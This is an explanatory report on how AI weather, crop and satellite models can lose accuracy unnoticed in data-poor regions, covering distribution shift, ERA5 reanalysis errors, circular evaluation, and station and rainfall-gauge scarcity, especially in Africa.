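# Using weather, crop and satellite models in regions with little ground data

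## How a model can fail unnoticed where there is little data

Computer models now forecast the weather, identify crops and map land cover for nearly every place on Earth, including places where almost nobody measures these things on the ground. Many use machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its output closely matches a large set of past examples. Most of the examples come from regions with many weather stations, regular farm surveys and well-mapped fields. A model is trained on data from its source region and used in its target region. When the two differ, the model can lose accuracy, and if the target region has few measurements, nobody may notice.

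Lower cost explains much of the recent spread of AI weather models. A reliable forecast used to need a supercomputer worth around $100 million, while a trained AI model produces a ten-day forecast in minutes on a single chip, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026). This makes forecasting affordable for weather services that could never pay for it before. Checking a forecast has not become cheaper in the same way, because it still requires instruments on the ground.

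### What the models learn from

Ground truth means measurements that people or instruments take on site, such as readings from weather stations and rain gauges, field surveys, and harvest cuts, in which a surveyor weighs the crop from a marked patch of a field. Weather, crop and mapping models all depend on these measurements, but in different ways.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a gridded record of past weather that blends observations with a physical model's short forecasts. They are trained to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, with the smallest average squared difference from ERA5, and they reach ten days ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that observations of temperature and pressure enter ERA5 directly,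 while its rainfall comes from the physical model's calculations. Where there are few observations, they constrain the whole record much less. For example, reanalyses contain strong drying patterns in the southern and central Amazon that the observational records lack.

A crop classifier learns from fields where a surveyor has recorded the position and the crop, such as maize. The developer pairs each record with satellite images of the same spot through the season, often as a sequence of greenness values, and the classifier learns which sequences go with which crop. It then assigns a crop to every pixel in the map, including the millions that no surveyor visited.

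Satellite models that map land cover, tree height or household wealth work the same way with other labels. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which trains on a large archive of unlabelled images and turns each place into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. A developer can then fit a small classifier to the embeddings with far fewer labels, but those labels still come from particular places.

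### Skill and calibration

A forecast can have a small error and still be useless. Forecasters therefore measure skill, which is how much better a forecast is than a baseline. The usual baseline is climatology, the normal weather for that place and date:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of climatology)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and a forecast no better than climatology, the long-term average for the date, scores 0. If climatology misses the daily temperature by 4 °C in a European winter and a forecast misses by 2 °C, the forecast's skill is 0.5. Near the equator, where temperature changes little from day to day, climatology might miss by only 1 °C. A forecast there that also misses by 1 °C has half the error of the European forecast, but its skill is 0.

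A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated classifier labels a set of pixels with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of such days. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so a classifier can be very well calibrated in France and badly overconfident in Zambia.

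### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Any of three distributions can differ between regions: p(x), the distribution of inputs x, such as the satellite values for a pixel; p(y), the distribution of outcomes y, such as the crop growing there; and p(y | x), the probability of each outcome for a given input.

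Input shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. It happens, for example, when a crop classifier trained on fields in the American Midwest is applied to smallholder plots, which are often under half a hectare. A 250-metre pixel from NASA's MODIS sensors covers 6.25 hectares. A 60-hectare Midwestern field fills about nine such pixels, each containing one crop, while a half-hectare plot takes up 8% of one pixel and the rest holds neighbours' crops, trees and footpaths. The training data therefore include almost no mixed pixels and don't constrain how the classifier labels them. Finer pixels reduce the problem, but even at ten-metre resolution, many of the pixels covering a plot 20 metres across fall on its edge.

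Frequency shift is a change in p(y), such as a different mix of crops. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of maize fields and wrongly labels 10% of other fields as maize. In a source region where 60 of every 100 fields grow maize, it correctly maps 54 of them and adds 4 false ones, so 93% of the mapped maize is real. In a target region where 10 of every 100 fields grow maize, it correctly maps 9 and adds 9 false ones, so half the mapped maize is something else and the map shows nearly twice the true maize area. Overall accuracy is 90% in both regions, so it doesn't reveal the error. Similarly, a yield model trained on harvests of ten tonnes per hectare has had few examples of two-tonne harvests to learn from.

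Relation shift is a change in p(y | x), where the same input corresponds to a different outcome. In northern France, a field that is green in March is probably winter wheat, because farmers have not yet sown their maize. In Zambia, farmers plant maize around November or December, so a field that is just as green in March is probably maize.

Machine-learning papers call these covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. Regions usually combine them, but each is detected differently. A developer can detect input shift from images alone, by comparing target pixels with training pixels. Crop statistics, where they exist, may reveal a frequency shift. A relation shift can leave the images looking ordinary, in which case someone has to check in the field.

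### Why the failure is silent

A model fails silently when it loses accuracy and neither its output nor its reported confidence shows the loss. One reason this can happen is that the output looks complete even where it is wrong. A broken rain gauge leaves a gap in the record, and a cloud leaves a hole in a satellite image, but a forecasting model returns a value at every grid point. Similarly, a classifier assigns every pixel a crop from its list, even where the field grows a crop that is not on the list. Mozaffari and colleagues criticize reanalysis on the same grounds, because its "maps without gaps" give an impression of uniform quality across the globe.

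Confidence scores do not necessarily help. A classifier's score reflects how clearly an input falls on one side of the boundaries learned from the training data. The Zambian maize field may fall far on the wheat side of a boundary learned from French fields, and the classifier will then label it wheat with high confidence.

A good global average can hide large errors in some regions. If a region contributes 5% of the test points and the error there doubles, the global error rises by only 5%. Manuel Linsenmeier and Jeffrey Shrader found that next-day temperature forecasts in some poor countries are less accurate than week-ahead forecasts in rich countries. Hannah Ritchie writes in Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* that this gap is almost as wide as it was in the 1980s. AI models have not closed it. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a comparison in which AIFS,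 the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), outperformed the centre's physical model overall, with larger gains in wealthier and more densely populated regions.

Mozaffari and colleagues attribute part of this to training. They argue that because the algorithm reduces a global average error, it fits well-observed latitudes at the expense of the others. The argument is strongest for models that learn directly from stations or labelled fields, where a region with few data points contributes little to the average. ERA5 supplies a value for every grid cell, so a model that learns from it gets plenty of examples from central Africa, and the problem there is more their quality than their number.

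Model errors go unnoticed mainly because a region with little ground data lacks the people and records that would catch them. In a well-measured country, people can check a forecast against station readings the next day and a crop map against the statistics office's acreage figures. Elsewhere, people may notice an error only when it causes someone a loss. Frank Annor, who heads the African station network TAHMO, told the science magazine Eos (2025) that inaccurate rainfall accounting leaves some farmers struggling to get insurance claims paid.

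### How much ground data there is

Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) have agreed an international standard for weather observations, the Global Basic Observing Network. It requires a surface station roughly every 200 kilometres and a station launching weather balloons, which measure the air above, roughly every 500. SOFF, the UN fund that pays for such stations, puts the baseline for the least developed countries and small island states at 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the balloon stations in its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations report data. According to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (July 2026), nearly 90% of the required observations are still missing across 77 countries. Worldwide, 65 WMO members met the surface standard in the third quarter of 2026 and about 32 met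 the balloon standard, according to NewsNext's *Data gaps hinder AI's disaster forecasting potential* (2026), a news report of a climate-summit briefing.

Africa has the thinnest weather station network of any continent. Its density of stations that meet WMO standards is an eighth of the recommended level, Eos reported, and Germany has more reporting surface stations than the whole continent.

A station shown on a map may also send no reports. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS, 2026) tracked 40 of its stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories from April 2025 to March 2026. It received 246 of the 480 monthly reports it expected, or 51%.

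Africa's weather station networks grew at about the same pace as other continents' in the first half of the twentieth century, but Africa now has less than a third of the stations it once had. Eos attributes the losses to conflict and to the economic depression of the late 1980s and 1990s. Rwanda went from more than 50 reporting stations to fewer than 10 during and after the 1994 genocide, and its network took nearly 15 years to recover. Uganda had about 500 stations in the 1960s and fewer than 100 by 2001. The number of weather balloon soundings worldwide rose by about 10% between 2002 and 2013, mostly because existing stations launched more often, but coverage over much of Africa stayed poor.

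Funding has recently begun to pay for more stations. By April 2026 SOFF had approved $126 million for work in 23 countries, and by July WMO counted 26 countries. Rwanda went from one station that meets the global standard to four. TAHMO has put up more than 750 low-cost stations in 23 countries. SOFF also cites ECMWF experiments in which extra observations in data-poor regions cut forecast errors by more than 30% in Africa and up to 20% in the Pacific islands. SOFF uses that result to raise money, and an extension of the experiments to forecasts of one to five days is still under study, but forecasters would expect more observations to reduce errors.

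3D-PAWS, a project that had installed more than 250 3D-printed weather stations, many of them in Africa, lost a major funder when the United States closed its aid agency USAID in 2025. Rich countries also have gaps in their data, but these are easier to see. For months in 2026, much of the central and western United States had no morning weather balloon launches, and meteorologists could see this at a glance on the daily national map. Gerard (2026) reports in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that the launches resumed on 1 November, except in Alaska, where the problems seem to continue.

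Surveys, which supply the labels for crop and wealth maps, have fared worse over the past two years. For *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys (2025) sent a questionnaire to the statistical offices of 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 offices that gave usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 from low-income countries. Those 45 offices reported 181 affected surveys. They had cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. About 40% of the 45 offices reported harm to agricultural censuses. Only 52% of the offices contacted replied, and the Task Force warns against treating the figures as representative.

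The Demographic and Health Surveys, a household survey programme that researchers have also used to train satellite models of wealth, lost their US funding in early 2025. This disrupted about 60 planned surveys, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a UK parliamentary committee, and emergency grants now fund part of the programme until June 2028.

Zambia published the results of its 2024 farm survey in September 2026, and Burkina Faso published those of its 2024/25 survey in October, according to FAO's *Agricultural integrated survey programme (AGRISurvey)*. But James Henderson notes in a policy brief that the Gates Foundation is the only contributor to technical assistance under 50x2030, the main international programme for such surveys, and that the funding needs renewal in 2027.

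### The measurement trap

Developers can test whether a model transfers by keeping a whole region out of training and using its data only for scoring. But this held-out region test requires ground data, so they can hold out only regions that have some. Transfer scores therefore come mostly from places with stations, surveys or labelled fields, and the model's accuracy in the places with the least data goes unmeasured.

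Suppose a developer trains a model without data from Kenya, where TAHMO stations have worked well for a decade, then tests it there and gets a good score. The score is evidence of how the model performs in Kenya, but applying it to Chad, which delivered 3% of its required surface observations as of October 2024, means assuming that Chad differs from the training region no more than Kenya does. That assumption might hold for temperature and fail for crops. Unmeasured places are probably harder to model on average, because the war and poverty that thin out station networks also go with small plots and patchy farm records. This is an inference, though, and a dry region with one main crop and one short rainy season could be easy to model.

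A model can also fail unnoticed in parts of a country. Tufa Dinku, a climate scientist at Columbia University, told Eos that Africa's reporting stations often stand along roads or in cities. A national test using such stations gives little evidence of how well a model works on the farmland between them, where people most need the forecast.

The ERA5 reanalysis has a value for Chad on every day of its record, so a model can be scored there even without ground observations. Mozaffari and colleagues note that many benchmarks use ERA5 as their reference and so inherit its weaknesses. In a region with few observations, a good score against ERA5 mainly shows that the AI model has reproduced the physical model behind the reanalysis.

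New stations cannot fill gaps in past records. In 2023, floods around Lake Kivu, which lies between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, killed at least 595 people. World Weather Attribution tried to work out whether climate change had played a part, but could not reach a confident answer because rainfall records were too scarce. A station that starts reporting there in 2027 can be used to test a model only on the seasons that follow.

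## What to check a weather forecast against

Scoring a forecast requires a record of the weather that followed. In a country with few stations, the only complete record is usually a reanalysis such as ERA5. How reliable a score against ERA5 is there depends on how much of the record comes from measurements rather than from the physical model that fills the gaps.

### How ECMWF builds ERA5

ECMWF builds ERA5 in a repeating cycle. Its physical model starts from the previous estimate of the atmosphere and makes a short global forecast, called the background. A procedure named 4D-Var then adjusts the background to fit observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, buoys and stations over a 12-hour window. The adjusted state, called the analysis, goes into the record and becomes the starting point for the next forecast. The number of observations grew from about 750,000 a day in 1979 to 24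 million by 2019, according to Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*.

The temperature two metres above the ground, which is what a station thermometer measures, goes through a separate step. For each station, the software interpolates the background to the station's position and corrects for the difference between the station's altitude and the model's smoothed terrain, at 4.5 °C per kilometre. It discards readings that differ from the background by more than 7.5 °C. It then corrects each grid point using the remaining differences at the 50 nearest stations:

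analysis = background + sum of [weight × (station reading − background at the station)]

The weight given to a station shrinks with distance, over a few hundred kilometres, and with difference in altitude. It also depends on the error ECMWF expects from each source, 1.5 °C for the background and 2 °C for a station. A thermometer is more accurate than that, but a reading from one spot can be a poor estimate of the average over a 31-kilometre grid cell.

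These figures give a single station at the grid point a weight of 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36. If the model's background is 30 °C and the station reads 33 °C, ERA5 gives 31.1 °C. Ten stations close together have a combined weight of about 0.85 because their separate errors partly average out, so if they average 33 °C, ERA5 gives 32.5 °C. With no station in range, ERA5 gives the model's 30 °C. Satellite data still constrain ERA5's estimates higher in the atmosphere, but where stations are few, its surface temperature is mostly a short forecast from ECMWF's model.

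In a sparse network, a few bad reports can also affect a very large area, because the software looks for the 50 nearest stations however far away they are. Christensen and colleagues found an example in Ethiopia. They were studying the errors of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, by comparing its six-hour forecasts with ERA5. On some mornings GraphCast was up to 5 °C colder than ERA5 across an area about 1,000 kilometres wide, centred on Addis Ababa.

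The error was in ERA5. ECMWF's own background forecasts matched GraphCast, and ERA5 showed nothing unusual on the same days in cloud cover, humidity or temperatures higher up. The cause was a cluster of station reports taken at non-standard times. At 06:00 UTC, which is nine in the morning in Ethiopia, the temperature is changing quickly, so a mistimed report can be several degrees off. The quality check usually discarded these reports, but those that passed raised ERA5's temperatures across the whole region, because only 20 to 30 observations typically constrain an area of about 700 by 700 kilometres.

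This happened on 7.2% of dates at that hour in 2014–16. In the four earlier years the researchers checked, the share ranged from 0.5% in 2000 to 8% in 1980. ERA5's uncertainty estimate, the spread between ten parallel reanalyses, barely rose on the worst days at Addis Ababa. It was 0.51 °C on those days, when the error was about 3 °C, and about 0.45 °C on other days. GraphCast was trained on ERA5 but was largely unaffected by the false warm mornings, losing a little skill over the region. Scoring it against ERA5 would have counted its better forecasts as wrong.

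### Training, starting and scoring on the same data

Most AI weather models depend on ERA5, or something close to it, for training, starting conditions and evaluation. GraphCast was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. It starts each forecast from the two most recent states of the atmosphere, which researchers often take from ERA5 and weather services take from an operational analysis. Evaluators often score the forecasts against ERA5 as well.

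When a model is trained on ERA5, started from ERA5 and scored against ERA5, the score doesn't reveal errors in ERA5 itself. Suppose ERA5 is always 2 °C too warm in a mountain valley that has no station. The model will forecast the valley 2 °C too warm, and the score won't include that error. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, describe the usual way of testing AI weather models as circular for this reason.

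Using ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference does not solve the problem. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *HealDA* that ERA5 and the operational analysis use the same input data and similar software, so the difference between the two probably understates ERA5's true error.

*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) compares GraphCast with ECMWF's physical model, measuring both against the same analysis that started their forecasts. The measured error at hour zero is therefore zero for both models everywhere in Brazil, including parts of the Amazon with hardly any stations. The comparison is a fair test of which model better predicts how the analysis will change over the next ten days, but it is much weaker evidence of how close either forecast comes to the temperature in a particular town.

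The choice of reference can also change which model looks better. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues found that small changes in scoring, such as using a different reference analysis, can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours of forecast range. Weather services need about a decade of conventional model development to gain 24 hours of skill. In one of their examples, a smoother reference makes probabilistic forecasts look better than they are.

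### Whether forecasts are worse in poor countries

Two studies of rich and poor countries seem to contradict each other. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, scored six AI models' forecasts for 2020 against ERA5 and grouped the errors by each country's World Bank income class. They scored temperature at a pressure of 850 hectopascals, roughly 1.5 kilometres above sea level, and geopotential at 500 hectopascals, a measure of how high that pressure level lies, which traces the large-scale highs and lows. Both were scored on a coarse grid of 1.5 degrees, about 165 kilometres at the equator.

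Four of the six models did worst in low-income countries when forecasting 12 hours ahead. At 48 hours and beyond, all six had larger errors the higher a country's income was.

In 12-hour forecasts, the gap between the income groups with the lowest and highest temperature errors was only 0.05 to 0.08 °C, depending on the model. It was 0.08 to 0.20 °C at 48 hours and 1.6 to 2.1 °C at ten days.

Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, found that week-ahead temperature forecasts in rich countries were, on average, more accurate than next-day forecasts in poor ones. They studied numerical weather predictions, which come from physical models, and did not test AI models.

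Much of the apparent conflict could come from how each study measures accuracy. Masi and Balestriero used the root mean square error, which is in degrees. Error in degrees tends to be smaller in the tropics, where most low-income countries lie and temperature varies less. The skill score from the previous section corrects for this, and forecasters often square its ratio:

skill = 1 − (error ÷ usual variation)²

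The error here is the root mean square error, and the usual variation is the standard deviation of the temperature around its normal value for the date. A forecast that always gives climatology has an error equal to that standard deviation, so a score of 0 still means no better than climatology. If the error and the standard deviation are both squared, the score gives the share of the ordinary variation in the weather that the forecast accounts for.

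In an invented example, a week-ahead forecast in a European country has an error of 2.5 °C where the temperature usually varies by 5 °C around its normal value, so its skill is 1 − (2.5 ÷ 5)² = 0.75. A next-day forecast in a tropical country has an error of 1.4 °C where the usual variation is 1.5 °C, so its skill is 1 − (1.4 ÷ 1.5)² = 0.13. The tropical forecast has the smaller error in degrees and would do better in a comparison like *SAFE*, but the European forecast, even a week ahead, is far more useful to someone who already knows the normal weather for the season.

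The same reasoning explains why the gap in *SAFE* grows with time. A forecast that has lost all skill and falls back on climatology is wrong by about 1.5 °C in this tropical country and by 5 °C in the European one, so after ten days, error in degrees mostly reflects how changeable the local weather is. At 12 hours, errors have had little time to grow and the quality of the starting state probably matters more, which might be why four models did worst in low-income countries at that range. These explanations haven't been tested on Masi and Balestriero's data, because they mention a scale-free measure, the anomaly correlation, but report their results in root mean square error.

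If Linsenmeier and Shrader measured accuracy relative to local variation, the two findings are compatible, as the invented example shows. If they measured it in degrees, the findings must differ for another reason, such as the models, the height at which the temperature is forecast, or the reference. The first reading fits better with their explanation of the gap. In a later version of *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, they attribute it both to how predictable the weather is in each region and to unequal observing networks. New stations would close only the part due to unequal networks.

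ForecastWatch, a company that checks commercial forecasts, found that they are better overall in the tropics than elsewhere. But when it compared them with a forecast that today's weather will continue, the most skilful forecasts in the world were for Jamestown, New York.

AI models may widen the gap between regions even while improving forecasts in most of them. In *Whose weather is it?*, Olivetti and Messori (2025) counted the grid points where the AI model AIFS had a lower error than ECMWF's physical model, and found larger gains in wealthy, densely populated areas. They used ERA5 as the truth, so their comparison is least reliable in the regions with the fewest observations.

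The right measure depends on the decision. A farmer choosing between the forecast and the usual planting date needs to know whether the forecast is more accurate than climatology. Someone who must keep stored seed below a certain temperature may care more about the error in degrees.

### Scores against stations

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri scored seven AI models over India in 2022, against both ERA5 and 458 stations of the Indian weather service. For near-surface temperature and wind, the average errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, they were about twice as large.

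The models also tended to score best against the data they had trained on. Nearly all had their lowest errors against ERA5. The exception was Aurora, which had trained on output from sixteen sources and scored best against ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecasts. GraphCast scored best against ERA5 for the first day and against the high-resolution forecasts after that, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on five years of those forecasts.

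The ranking of the models also depended on the quantity being forecast. AIFS and Aurora were the most accurate for temperature, while GraphCast and FourCastNet, an earlier AI model, had the smallest errors for east–west wind. A weather service that picks the model with the best global score could get less accurate forecasts of the quantity it cares about.

Part of the extra error against stations does not come from the models. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, found larger errors against stations than against a grid for every model they tested in the United States, including the physical ones. They expected this, because a thermometer responds to a nearby hill or a passing cloud, while a grid cell averages over both. The 15 to 45% in India is therefore an upper estimate of how much the scores against ERA5 understated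 the models' errors.

A model trained on a reanalysis tends to repeat the reanalysis's errors. *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* (Wahl, 2026) suggests separating these from the errors the model adds by scoring the reanalysis and the forecast at the same stations. If ERA5's error is 1.8 °C and a one-day forecast's is 2.0 °C, most of the forecast's error probably came from ERA5 or from the mismatch between a point and a grid cell. If ERA5's error is only 1.0 °C and the forecast's is still 2.0 °C, the model has added a good deal of error. A forecast that beats ERA5 at the stations must have obtained information from another source, which is worth identifying.

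The most worrying result comes from stations in Africa. Teofilo Ligawa, Austin Kaburia and Ciira wa Maina (IST-Africa 2025) ran GraphCast and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 stations across the continent. The errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice as large as is typical for Europe, according to Russo (2026), who wrote about the project for the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosted it. Since temperature varies less in much of Africa than in Europe, twice the error in degrees would mean an even larger gap in skill.

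The European figure is a typical value and may not come from the same test, which weakens the comparison. If it was measured against a reanalysis, some of the doubling is due to the change of reference. Maina attributes the errors to ERA5, which does not always capture local African weather patterns. His group now combines ERA5 with readings from the TAHMO network, but DSAIL's *Weather Monitoring* notes that these stations also leave significant gaps.

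Even a country with a good weather service can get worse forecasts than Europe. *Towards Affordable Weather Forecasting in South Africa* found that Aurora did worse over South Africa than over Europe and the United States.

### Starting conditions and missing observations

A forecast can be wrong because the model is wrong or because the model started from a wrong picture of the atmosphere. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues give an approximate formula for how the two combine:

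error after time t ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δλ) × t)

Here λ is the rate at which small differences grow in the real atmosphere, which is chaotic, and δλ is the extra growth caused by flaws in the model. The value of λ corresponds to errors that roughly double every day. A starting error of 0.5 °C becomes 1 °C after one day and 2 °C after two, until the growth levels off. A starting error of 1 °C reaches 2 °C after one day, so doubling the starting error shortens the forecast range by about a day.

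Their own system fits this rule fairly well. *HealDA* uses fewer kinds of instrument than ECMWF. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, its starting state differs from ERA5 by about 5 metres, compared with about 2.5 metres for ECMWF's operational analysis. When the researchers ran existing AI models from this starting state, the forecasts lost less than one day of range, and the errors grew at much the same rate as before. Training a better forecast model would reduce δλ but would not repair a poor starting state. Even a perfect AI model would make worse forecasts for a region with few observations, at least for the first days.

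Researchers can directly measure the value of a set of observations by running the same forecasting system with and without them and comparing the results. The ECMWF experiments that SOFF cites instead estimate the value of extra observations, most of which don't exist yet. The choice of reference matters here too, because comparing both runs with an analysis that includes the observations being tested favors the run that used them.

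Zhao and colleagues also withheld some US stations when training ObsCast, a system that learns only from observations, without any reanalysis. They compared its estimates of current conditions with those of the standard US analysis. ObsCast's temperature error was 11.2% lower than that of the US analysis at stations it had trained on and 5.9% lower at the held-out stations. For dew point, a measure of humidity, the advantage fell from 12.9% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system is reliable at places without stations.

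That conclusion holds for the United States, where a held-out station usually has radar coverage and other stations nearby. A village in Chad may have neither. ObsCast's forecasts were also markedly worse along the northern edge of the United States, where the system lacked continuous information about air arriving from Canada, and a region surrounded by sparsely observed land has that problem on every side.

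Even a test that removed half of the US stations would provide little evidence about sparse networks. Using the ERA5 weights above, and assuming for simplicity that all the stations are close to the grid point, fifty stations have a combined weight of 0.97, and removing half of them lowers it to 0.93. Two stations have a combined weight of 0.53. Removing one lowers it to 0.36, and removing the other lowers it to zero. Halving a dense network has little effect because the remaining stations provide nearly the same information.

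Satellites could reduce the dependence on stations. *FuXi Weather* (2024) describes an AI system that starts its forecasts from satellite data. Over central Africa, its anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for all ten days, while ECMWF's physical model fell below that level after about two days.

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues are more sceptical about FuXi Weather in general. It beats the physical model only at longer ranges, where its forecasts are heavily smoothed, and smoothing lowers the usual error scores. Its starting state differs from ERA5 about as much as a 42-hour forecast does. Gridded references also contain the fewest measurements over central Africa, so a test against local stations would be needed to know how much of the reported ten days of skill is real.

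### How to choose a reference

The right reference depends on the region and on the use of the forecast. The following order of steps works for most cases.

1. Start with the decision. Write down the quantity, the place, the height above ground and the number of days ahead that matter. A score for temperature at 850 hectopascals is of little use to a farmer in the Ethiopian Highlands, where much of the land is higher than that level.

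2. Check how far each candidate reference overlaps with the model. The model may have trained on it, started from it, or both. Stations are the best reference if neither the model nor the reanalysis has used them. ERA5 fits the stations that feed into it partly by construction, so a comparison at those stations will make ERA5 look better than it is in the land between them.

3. Clean the station data. The forecasting company meteoblue, in *Forecast Transparency*, reports that only about 60% of the stations it collects meet its standards for checking forecasts. Common faults include sensors that get stuck on one value, thermometers in direct sun, and readings taken at non-standard times, like those in Ethiopia. It is safer to compare a suspicious reading with neighbouring stations and with the station's own history than with a forecast. A filter that discards every reading far from the model's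 value will also discard the days when the model was badly wrong.

4. Allow for the difference between a point and a grid cell. A station 600 metres below the average height of its cell will read about 2.7 °C warmer than the cell at ECMWF's rate of 4.5 °C per kilometre. The true rate changes with the weather and the time of day, so this correction is approximate. Where a cell contains several stations, their average is a better match for the forecast. For rainfall the mismatch is much larger, and the available reference datasets disagree with each other.

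5. Score several things at the same stations on the same days: the forecast, the reanalysis, climatology, and whatever forecast people in the region use now. Climatology needs a long record. Where a station has only two or three years of data, yesterday's weather can serve as the baseline instead. The last comparison differs by country. *Aardvark weather* (2024), which describes a system that forecasts directly from observations, reports scores at stations separately for the United States, Europe, West Africa and the Pacific. In the United States it also compares the system with the national weather service's finished forecasts, because some agencies elsewhere rely on raw output from ECMWF's model.

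6. Report the error in degrees and the skill, separately for each season and each number of days ahead. In the Brazilian comparison, GraphCast beat the physical model in every region in March, October and January. In July, in the south of the country, its score for the 500-hectopascal geopotential five days ahead fell to about half of the level at which the two models are equal. An average over the four months would have hidden this.

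Where a region has no usable stations, an evaluator can score the forecast against two reanalyses from different centres, such as ERA5 and NASA's MERRA-2. If the two disagree by 2 °C, at least one is off by 1 °C or more, and a forecast error smaller than that means little. If they agree, the evidence is still weak, because both draw on many of the same observations. A good score then shows only that the forecast agrees with the reanalyses. A few well-maintained thermometers, read for a full year where people will use the forecast, would provide better evidence than either dataset.

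## Scoring rainfall forecasts when reference datasets disagree

Many farmers in the tropics need rainfall forecasts more than any other kind, and rainfall is the hardest quantity to check. A thermometer usually gives a fair idea of the temperature a few kilometres away, but a rain gauge can stay dry while a storm floods the next village. Few gauges in Africa report their readings internationally, so evaluators mostly score rainfall forecasts against satellite products, which are themselves models and disagree with one another.

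### Why rainfall is the hard case

Much tropical rain comes from convective storms, in which warm, moist air rises quickly over a small area. Most AI weather models use grid cells about 25 kilometres wide. If a storm 10 kilometres across drops 40 mm of rain inside one cell, it covers about an eighth of the cell, so the cell's average is about 5 mm. A gauge under the storm reads 40 mm and a gauge elsewhere in the cell reads zero, so neither matches a perfect forecast of the cell's average.

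Storms are also hard to locate correctly. If a model forecasts a storm one grid cell too far east, a squared-error score penalises it twice, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for forecasting rain where it didn't. Models trained on such a score learn to spread rain out, as Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, so they forecast too much drizzle and too few downpours. ERA5 has similar faults, producing rain in the tropics about twice as often as several satellite products do, and at the wrong time of day.

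Lamptey, Sahabi Abed and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and ways forward for sustainable weather and climate services in Africa*, attribute Africa's poor daily rainfall forecasts partly to the chaotic behaviour of convective storms, which is especially severe there, so some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Weather radar could at least show where the rain fell. Donors have spent many millions on radars for African countries, but very few of the radars deliver useful data because nobody funded their operation.

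The gauges are too far apart to replace radar. *MSWEP V3* (Wang, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) mapped the distance to the nearest of 57,666 daily gauges. Half of the world's land outside Antarctica is more than 79 kilometres from one, and most of Africa is more than 100 kilometres away. In arid Africa, the correlation between daily rainfall at two places falls to a little over a third within 200 kilometres, so a gauge 100 kilometres away is a weak guide to whether it rained on a particular farm.

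National weather services often have many more gauges than they share. For *Validation of the CHIRPS satellite rainfall estimates over eastern Africa*, Dinku, Funk and colleagues (2018) had access to about 1,400 stations in Tanzania and 1,100 in Ethiopia, of which about 600 and 500 passed quality checks. Each country shared only about 18 through the international weather network.

Gauge records also differ in what they count as a day. Observers usually empty the gauge in the morning, so a West African daily total typically covers the 24 hours up to about 08:00 UTC, and most of that rain fell on the previous date. Wang and colleagues compared a version of the satellite product IMERG with gauges and found that the average correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.52 when they used each gauge's actual reporting time instead of the calendar day. An evaluator who skips this step will count errors caused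 by mismatched reporting times as forecast errors.

### How the satellite products work

Satellites estimate rain in two main ways. Infrared sensors on geostationary satellites measure cloud-top temperature many times a day. Very cold tops usually mean tall storm clouds, but the link to rain on the ground is indirect. Microwave sensors respond more directly to the drops and ice inside the cloud, but they fly on low-orbiting satellites that pass over a given place only occasionally.

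IMERG, from NASA, relies mainly on microwave sensors. It calibrates their estimates against a satellite that carries a rain radar, moves the rain areas along between passes, and uses infrared data to help fill the gaps. It provides an estimate every half hour on a grid of about ten kilometres. The final version, released about three and a half months later, adjusts the estimates to a monthly total that includes gauge data. The gauges therefore correct the amount of rain in a month but not which days it fell on. IMERG is less reliable over mountains, coasts and snow. *Evaluating rainfall forecasts in Ecuador* (Iza Wong, 2025) compared it with 216 stations. It was the most accurate product below 800 metres and lost accuracy above 2,400 metres.

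CHIRPS, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, relies on infrared sensors and is widely used to monitor drought in Africa. Version 2 measures how long the clouds over each place were very cold during a five-day period. It converts this into a percentage of normal rainfall and multiplies that percentage by the normal amount for that place and time of year. If the clouds indicate 150% of normal and the normal amount is 20 mm, the estimate is 30 mm. It then adjusts the estimate towards the five nearest gauges and divides the total among the five days in proportion to each day's cold cloud.

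This design gives a reliable long-term average, but it misses rain from low, warm clouds, which is common on coasts and mountainsides. Dinku and colleagues compared CHIRPS with about 1,200 East African gauges and found it weakest in those places. Funk, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *The Climate Hazards Center Infrared Precipitation with Stations, Version 3*, report that version 2 also underestimates heavy rain and produces false drizzle. The Climate Data Guide's *CHIRPS* page advises caution with the daily values because they are five-day totals divided among the days.

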